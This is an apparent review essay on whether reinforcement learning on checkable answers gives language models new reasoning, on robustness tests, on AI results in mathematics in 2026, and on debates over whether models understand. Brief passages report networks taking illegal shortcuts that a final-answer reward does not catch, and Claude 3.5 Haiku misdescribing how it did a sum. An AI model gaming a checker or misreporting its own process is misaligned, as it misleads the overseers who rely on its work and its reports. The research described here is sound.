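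The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its practice problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of this movement is due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

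Chen and colleagues then restricted training to problems on which all eight solutions had failed. GRPO provides no training signal on these, so they used a rule that makes every wrong solution less likely, regardless of the other results. The score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the hard benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME problems, a refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On three other benchmarks, the refined method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. So the fall that Yue and colleagues reported is partly due to how developers distribute training across problems, but this experiment shows only a small gain in the range of problems the model can solve.

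Stronger evidence comes from problems that a base model practically never solves. ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) found gains on such problems, in this case puzzles made of letters, after unusually long training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted a cleaner test, with problems that no model could have met in pretraining. They invented a programming language for an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, and wrote new puzzles. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

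Ordinary training failed, as expected from the scoring rule, because no attempt ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. The model began to improve but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. When they switched back to rewarding only complete success, the share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. The model also solved every puzzle in a test set it had not practised on.

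Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a setting in which they could check every step as well as the answer. In their invented grammar, for example, "ae" may shrink to "c" and "bc" to "a". They first trained a small network from scratch on single steps like these. They then trained it to shrink long strings to one letter, rewarding it only if that final letter was right. They also limited the length of its output, so that solutions to the harder problems did not fit if written one step at a time.

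Before this practice, the network solved no problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as shrinking "bae" straight to "a", and it reused these combinations on new strings. An open language model showed the same effect when it practised simplifying logic circuits. On seven of nine circuits, it correctly applied a simplification that no demonstration had included and no practice problem had required.

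In this experiment, networks developed the combinations only if their pretraining had contained runs of consecutive shrinking steps. A network that had seen about as many shrinking steps, but more scattered, did not develop the combinations reliably. Reinforcement learning gave the starting network a better method built from parts it already had. The starting network might have solved some of the hard problems the slow way under a looser length limit, since that limit was the main reason they were hard.

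*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but calls it unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. There is less evidence from inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. It also reports features that training only amplified.

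On long problems the two sides may be describing the same thing, because gains in reliability at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities this way. Raising the reliability of each step from 70% to 95% takes a model from almost no chance of completing 50 steps, even in 1,024 attempts, to a 72% chance within 16. The many-attempts test would count this as a new ability, although the model only became more reliable at steps it could already take.

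### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

Whatever training adds may work only on problems that closely resemble the practice ones. Researchers test for this by altering familiar problems. The best-known results come from models of 2024 and early 2025 and are now dated, but critics still cite them.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. It generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new versions, which suggests that some models had been trained on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding conditions to the question lowered them even more. GPT-4o, OpenAI's strongest general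 model at the time, scored almost as well when only names and numbers changed.

Scores also varied from one test set to another, by more than 12 points for one small model and about 15 for another. Chance could explain much of this variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model had an 80% chance of getting any question right, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

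Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They added a remark to each problem that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut one small model's accuracy by more than 65%, and the reasoning model o1-preview also did much worse. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question, without the remark, did not help most of them.

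Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically. The kiwi error looks like a habit learned from school problems, in which every number usually matters. Children who have done many such problems might make it too. o1-mini still made the error in 2024 after extensive training on checkable answers, so that training had not removed the habit.

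### Longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made puzzles longer instead. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks. The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

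On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode almost always solved the puzzle with five disks and began to fail at eight. Near the size at which they stopped solving puzzles, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning than on easier ones, though they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

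Critics of the study objected that it counted a run as a failure if any move in the list was wrong. Under this scoring, accuracy can collapse as the number of disks grows even if the model's reasoning doesn't change. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and about three times in 100,000 with ten.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models from the same period did very well on 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the moves. The full list of 32,767 moves would not fit in the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed unless each move took fewer than two tokens. But this limit does not explain failures at eight or ten disks, because even at ten tokens a move, a list for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens.

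The program shows that the models could already produce the method, which is in many textbooks. This would also explain why supplying it did not help. But being able to write the program does not mean they could carry out a thousand moves by hand. Their weakness was in following a long series of steps exactly, which matters less for an agent that can run its own code and more when a long task cannot be turned into a program.

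*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some configurations of the river puzzle have no solution, so no model could have passed them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the solvable version with three pairs of people, which needs only 11 moves, typically breaking a rule after about four. Neither the length of the list nor the token limit explains that. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that long river puzzles are also rare on the web. If so, the models were relying on familiarity, as the critics say.

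### Unfamiliar languages and renamed rules

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested models on less familiar material in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They set easy programming tasks in two obscure languages, Brainf\*\*k and Befunge, and put the full rules and worked examples in the prompt. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, and Befunge programs run in any direction across a grid. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved. The prompts for the printing tasks included ten examples.

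| Model | Eight commands: print two letters | Eight commands: copy five characters | Eight commands: sort five items | Grid: print two letters | Grid: Fibonacci numbers | Grid: factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 95 | 1 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

All these models could sort a list in Python, but they had not learned sorting in a form they could carry into a new language. Han and colleagues blame pretraining, which they think ties reasoning to the text it came from. They propose training models by reward from the start, on artificial tasks. They report that in a small version of Go, imitating human games first restricted what a program later discovered by playing.

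The same table also contains the best early evidence for the opposite view. Of the models tested, only o1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it was far ahead on two of the three tasks in the eight-command language. This is only one model, and it differed from the others in other ways too, but the result suggests that training on checkable problems had improved its work in a language it had rarely seen.

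Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested how length and familiarity affect somewhat newer models. They gave the models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked for the exact position after one or more moves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was exactly right 96% of the time after one move and 73% after five. If each move independently had a 96% chance of being right, accuracy after five would be about 80%, so most of the decline again comes from small errors accumulating.

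One test removed familiar cues by replacing meaningful names in the rules, such as "cell" or "capture", with random strings or unrelated dictionary words. Gemini's score after five moves fell from 73% to 64% with random strings and to 52% with dictionary words. It evidently used the meanings of the names, but it kept most of its score without them. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 39% to 8% with random strings and to 1% with dictionary words, so the ability to work without meaningful names varied widely between models in 2025.

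In one of its errors, Gemini applied a restriction that the written rules of a farming game left out but that any sensible player would assume. Its answers counted as wrong because the task was to follow the rules as written. When the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes, Gemini identified the omission.

Newer models score higher than this. GPT-6 Astra recently scored 99.9% on the puzzles descended from Chollet's work, which are designed to be unfamiliar. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Neither result repeats the kiwi test or the river puzzle, but they do mean that the failures from 2024 and 2025 can't be used to describe what current models can do.

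### The mathematics of 2026

When a model solves an open problem, there is less reason to suspect that it had seen something similar than when it scores well on a benchmark, because no solution existed to copy. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it.

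The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it out. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can happen without an outside force. Terence Tao describes this in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

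AI's successes in mathematics extend beyond a single famous proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. djbinder also tested whether AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which may need less insight than a proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

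These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 conclusion that models only reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Each step in a new proof may resemble something in the literature, but that is also true of most human proofs. The results also count against Goertzel's claim that such systems cannot move far beyond what people have already written, at least in mathematics.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because larger models, better harnesses and the number of agents also contributed. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, argues more generally that apparent gains in reasoning are hard to attribute, because they may come from the prompt,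 the search tools or the checker rather than from better reasoning.

Success was also uneven. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that three of them contained a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on only about 9% of them, though even that is remarkable for open research problems.

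### Work that nobody can check

Mathematics suits these systems because a proof is easier to check than to find. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a computer only had to be able to check a proof, so nobody needed to know the answer in advance. A low success rate is tolerable because if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 64 attempts will usually produce a correct proof, and the checker will identify it.

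Suppose instead that a model is advising a company on whether to enter a new market. If 5% of its recommendations are sound, 64 attempts will yield about three sound ones, but the company has no reliable way to identify them, so only the chance of success on a single attempt matters. Training on checkable answers improves that chance most, so the objection that it only makes models reliable would be weak if the reliability carried over to such work.

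The evidence suggests that reasoning learned this way carries over to similar problems, but less so to more different ones. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, 450 steps of training raised single-attempt accuracy by 33 points on the practice problems and by 18 on held-back problems of the same kind. Sun and colleagues had models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, the models coped with harder versions and with new combinations of features they had practised separately. They did much worse on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat forever. All these tests had checkable answers, so none of them measured transfer to subjects as different as business advice or history.

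The reward also doesn't depend on how a model reached its answer. In the grammar experiment, a solution earned full marks if it had the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that discards failed attempts and trains the network to imitate successful ones. The network trained by imitation picked up many illegal shortcuts, while the one trained with GRPO used few, apparently because such shortcuts appeared more often in failed attempts, which GRPO penalises. Training on final answers can therefore improve the steps too, but only where bad steps tend to lead to answers that the checker rejects. A legal opinion or policy paper that makes a bad argument for a plausible conclusion may never be checked in this way.

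Researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent even when there is no answer key. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects studies in which models gave contradictory moral judgements when researchers slightly reworded the question, or reached different conclusions when the same information came in a different order. These studies appeared in 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. The method would work just as well on those newer models. If one could solve open problems but reversed its ethical advice after a change of wording, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

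Checking is also limited in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that it explains anything or that the question was worth asking. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to using famous problems as a benchmark. Tao and colleagues argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

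Most professional work also has some parts that a program can check and some that it can't. A program can confirm that the cases in a legal brief exist and that the quotations are accurate, but it can't confirm that the brief chose the right line of defence. Developers can extend the method by finding more parts of a job that a computer can test, and a later section discusses the cost of doing so. Karpathy's objection to human feedback still applies to the remaining parts.

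## Whether fluent answers rest on understanding

When no program can check an answer, people often ask whether the system that gave it understands the subject. A client trusts a lawyer's choice of defence partly because the lawyer seems to understand the case. Critics say language models only produce text that resembles the work of someone who understands. If they are right, a model could be reliable on familiar cases but go badly wrong on an unfamiliar one without any change in tone.

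"Understanding" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that a model's words refer to things, so that "coconut" in its output is about coconuts. It can mean that the model has an internal model of the world that it can use to predict what will happen. Or it can mean that the model applies what it knows flexibly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used this last meaning in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, where she called "doing the right thing in a new situation" part of the core of understanding.

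A system can have one of these without the others. A toddler can point to a kettle without knowing that it can burn him. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red wine stains, but can't pick out anything red by sight. A chess program can predict the result of any move but can't apply this ability outside chess.

### A machine that looks up its replies

People usually judge understanding by behaviour. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that behaviour can never be enough to establish it. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second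 sentence, it finds those that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would talk sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

If the argument is sound, no conversation, however good, guarantees that a system is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces its replies. But the argument doesn't require a machine to think as people do. Block accepts that Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent, and that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

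A language model cannot be a lookup table of every sensible conversation, like the one Block imagines. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. GPT-3 had only about 10¹¹ weights, far too few to store them all, so it had to work out most of its replies. Block's own argument survives this because it only requires that the machine be logically possible, but his example can't be used directly against language models.

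A critic can reply that faking intelligence takes fewer resources than Block's machine would need. Block himself thought that some stored conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We can call Block's machine unintelligent because he told us exactly how it works, but researchers have to find out how a trained network works.

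### Text without the things it is about

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, base their argument on the training data instead. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They define understanding as recovering the speaker's intention from the words.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what a coconut is, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear later chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus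 cannot give a useful answer.

If the argument is sound, a system cannot learn from any amount of text which things its words refer to. The catapult example supports this conclusion, since the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The bear example is less convincing, because an octopus that had read a thousand accounts of bear attacks could give A good advice without being able to recognise a bear. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models answer such questions sensibly, so they have learned a good deal about bears, either from text or from other training.

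The argument also applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller exempt training on photos paired with text, and on dialogues with notes on whether the communication succeeded. Human feedback resembles the second, because a rater's choice indicates which answer better did what the user asked. Many leading models also train on captioned images. So the argument applies to a base model trained only on text, but not directly to the fine-tuned systems that critics usually have in mind. A critic could still object that these extra signals carry little information, as InstructGPT's rankings did.

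One of their examples raises a difficulty even for pure text. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but has never seen a program run, and they say it could not learn to execute programs. They concede that the code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, but reply that developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret these. Pretraining seems to favour learning this anyway, because a model that can work out a program's output will better predict the next token in a test.

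The critics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they go together, "without any reference to meaning". According to the paper, the results look meaningful because people automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions behind any text they read, and so supply the coherence themselves. If this is right, the impression that a model understands is weak evidence that it does, though it isn't evidence that the model lacks understanding.

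Bender, Gebru and colleagues also say that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world. Researchers have since looked inside the networks to check this claim.

### A game board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) used the board game Othello as a simple stand-in for the world. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

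For each square, they then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the main network's internal activity whether the square is black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 26.2% of the time on an untrained one. The untrained network serves as a control, because a capable probe might itself compute much of the board from any trace of the moves.

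The network might have represented the board without using that representation. To check this, the researchers altered the network's internal activity to represent a different position, and its predictions changed to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore treats the experiment as causal evidence that the network uses the representation.

Simpler probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the network's activity, had done badly, so the complex probes might have computed part of the board state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. A weighted sum can read off "mine" and "yours" directly but can't easily convert them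 to black and white. The 2025 retest extended the work to seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that models learn the board.

Predicting sequences can produce a world model, as the Othello network shows. But the result may not carry over to models trained on everyday text, because the network trained only on Othello, and a list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, while everyday text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

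Some similar evidence comes from a model trained on ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", internal features representing Texas became active. When the researchers replaced these with features representing California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently combined two facts rather than just repeating a familiar sentence. The 2026 study of reasoning features from the previous section suggests that later training can also build such internal structure.

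Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model added two-digit numbers along two paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

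A network can also predict well with a very poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always gave a legal next turn and usually found a working route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained many streets that do not exist, some passing over others at impossible angles.

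A driver could get a similar result by memorising thousands of routes without realising that some of them pass the same church. The driver would make every turn on those routes correctly but would be lost if a street closed, because finding a way round depends on knowing where the routes meet. When Vafa and colleagues closed 1% of the streets, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

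The usual test misses such faults because it checks only the next turn. If a network treats two different junctions as the same, and both allow the same turns, its next direction will be legal at either one. The mistake will only matter later, when the route ends up somewhere unexpected. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. Any continuation that completes one journey should also complete another that has reached the same junction and has the same destination, while some continuation should work for only one of two journeys that have reached different junctions. The networks often failed both tests.

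Networks trained on random journeys formed better maps than those trained on sensible ones, probably because they saw more unusual turns. A network trained on random Othello games also had a much more coherent model of the game than one trained on championship games. This may matter for language models, since most text describes fairly ordinary situations.

A later study by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions accurately. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but not forces.

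These networks were trained only on routes or orbits, so we can't infer from their failures how coherent the leading language models' world models are. But the failures do show that a high score on ordinary cases can't settle the question. The random-journey result matters for the critics' case too, because it suggests that the quality of the map depends on the training data and isn't fixed by token prediction itself.

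### What text leaves out about the physical world

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun also uses the planets as an example. For centuries, people predicted the planets' movements quite well, although some planets seemed at times to go backwards across the sky. The backward motion makes sense once we treat Earth as another planet going round the Sun. LeCun thinks intelligence depends on finding representations like this, which keep what helps with prediction and drop the rest.

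LeCun's case against language models starts with how they predict the next token. The set of possible tokens is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the fine detail in the next frame can't be predicted from the previous ones. Researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun says this doesn't work well. He wants systems to predict an abstract description of the scene instead, and calls his design for this JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture).

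He also argues that text is a small source of information compared with sight. The Decoder reports that in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, he said a large model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. He said a four-year-old has taken in about as much data, 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes alone. The article's figure of 20 megabytes a second would give about ten times that amount over 16,000 waking hours. But the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much there is to learn, because what the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next.

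In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) similarly points out that young children and animals learn quickly without language. If LeCun's argument is sound, predicting text is a bad way to learn physical skills, and he can point out that no robot clears the dinner table. But language models could still have a usable world model of subjects that people work out largely in writing, such as mathematics, programming or contract law.

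LeCun's claim about planning applies only to "pure" language models. To plan, a system needs to predict the state that would follow from an imagined action, and then search for actions that lead to the desired state. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search. He accepts that some systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best, but he no longer counts them as pure. The thousands of agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof would presumably not qualify as pure language models either.

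Brown argues in defence that a simple training objective can produce complicated abilities, as evolution did by favouring organisms that left more offspring. The Othello board supports this. But the comparison with evolution doesn't tell us which abilities will appear, and evolution acted on organisms in the physical world.

### The exchange in *Nature*

The San Diego scholars mentioned in the first section, Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026) that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge other people. They say we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous), without looking inside their heads.

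They sort the evidence into levels, as Johnson explains. The lowest level is holding an adequate conversation. In a 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. The next level is expert work, such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The level above that is revolutionary discoveries, which they do not require because few people make them. They conclude that the leading models pass the first two levels, and then answer ten objections.

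One objection is that language models have no world model. One reply is that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's machine would pass this test, since its programmers could have stored good answers to every such question. But the test can be hard to pass. The New York networks often gave wrong answers to questions such as "Which way would you go if this street were closed?" The reply is therefore reasonable as long as the questions go well beyond familiar cases.

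Another objection is that the models lack agency. Chen and colleagues agree that language models don't form independent goals, and that even AI agents typically wait for a user to set a task. But they argue that an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question accurately would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*. In the longer version that Marcus published, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including new ones. They also say that current models lack persistent goals and rely on people to set tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes.

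The oracle example responds well to the demand that an intelligent system have persistent goals of its own, since an employee who never proposes a project but can carry out any project is surely intelligent. But it is a poor answer to the complaint about evaluation and correction, because an oracle that is always accurate has no mistakes to find. A real system has to find its own mistakes, and a person who relied on a colleague to notice every error would not be directing their own reasoning.

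The scholars consider it a prejudice to require a body for intelligence. They point out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, a reader commenting on Daily Nous, replies that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is about learning from how one's surroundings respond. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets some such feedback, though far less than a child gets in a kitchen.

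Marcus and his co-authors mainly object that success on benchmarks only approximates intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photos with people in them, including new photos, despite having nothing like human abstract thought. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

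This result is useful, but the researchers found the difference in behaviour, by looking at confidence as well as the final rating. The example therefore supports more detailed tests, but it does not show that we can learn nothing about the underlying process from behaviour.

In their reply, they also dismissed AI solutions to open mathematics problems, arguing that some were obscure and that the models mainly recombined known techniques. Obscurity can't explain the later results in the previous section, and most human proofs also recombine known techniques.

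In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that comparing people with models is unfair because we know how the models work. On this view, statistical prediction of tokens explains what they do without any appeal to understanding. But a training objective doesn't reveal what a network has learned. Knowing that a network predicts Othello moves did not tell anyone that it kept track of the board. Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego scholars, told Johnson that researchers have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

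Maudlin has a better version of this objection. When we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are choosing the best explanation, so we should use everything we know about where the behaviour came from. Among plastic fruit, a quick look is not enough to tell whether an apple is real. Similarly, an exam result is weaker evidence of intelligence for a model that may have read the exam than for a student who hasn't. This is a good reason to give more weight to new problems, but success on them is still some evidence of intelligence.

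### Controls from the study of babies and animals

Mitchell proposes testing models the way psychologists test babies and animals, which also can't explain what they are thinking. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions one of the standard warnings, Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out correct answers with a hoof, but he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to small movements that questioners made without noticing.

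The experiment worked because the rival explanations predicted different results. A horse that could do sums would have answered correctly even when the questioner didn't know the answer. Asking it more sums to which the questioner knew the answer would not have shown which explanation was right.

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Mitchell describes a similar case in AI. A network classified skin lesions very accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photo, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. Measuring its accuracy did not reveal this. She also warns that exams designed for people assume the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet.

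With Martha Lewis, Mitchell applied this approach to letter puzzles. If "abcd" becomes "abce", most people and models will change "ijkl" to "ijkm". Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People still did well, while the GPT models available in early 2024 did worse. If people had done just as badly, the result would have been weak evidence of what models lack.

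Mitchell concludes that models are "jagged", excellent at some problems but unable to solve others that seem similar. Some of her evidence is old. The models that failed the kiwi problem, which she still cited in June 2026, date from 2024, but her general point doesn't depend on that example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. If so, a model that wins an olympiad medal may still make silly mistakes when planning a delivery round, and those mistakes wouldn't show that its mathematical ability is fake.

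Mitchell's method suggests a way to test for everyday understanding. A researcher could give a model two versions of the same delivery job, one with milk and one with tinned soup, without mentioning that milk spoils. The route or timing should differ if the model takes spoilage into account, whereas a model that has only learned what delivery plans look like may give the same plan for both.

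## Common sense: how it is tested and where models fail

Researchers have only recently begun to test common sense on a large scale with tasks like the milk delivery. They used to rely on published sets of multiple-choice questions. On these, the best systems improved from slightly better than guessing in 2016 to roughly human scores in 2023. This did little to settle whether the models had common sense, because many of the questions were flawed and the same models kept making silly mistakes elsewhere.

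Common sense is hard to learn from text because, as AAAI's report noted, writers leave out what they assume readers know. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, a blog post from March 2023, looked for the gaps this might leave. Asked about eating soup with a fork, GPT-4 suggested asking a colleague for a spoon, but also scooping up the soup with the fork. In another test, GPT-4 had to pick the odd one out in 1,000 sets of three everyday objects. It agreed with most people 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33% and a perfect predictor about 92%. From an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, GPT-4 picked the anchor because it is heavy, whereas people picked the banana peel, the only one that isn't manufactured. Such disagreements aren't clearly errors, because the questions have no correct answer and the people had seen pictures while GPT-4 saw only words.

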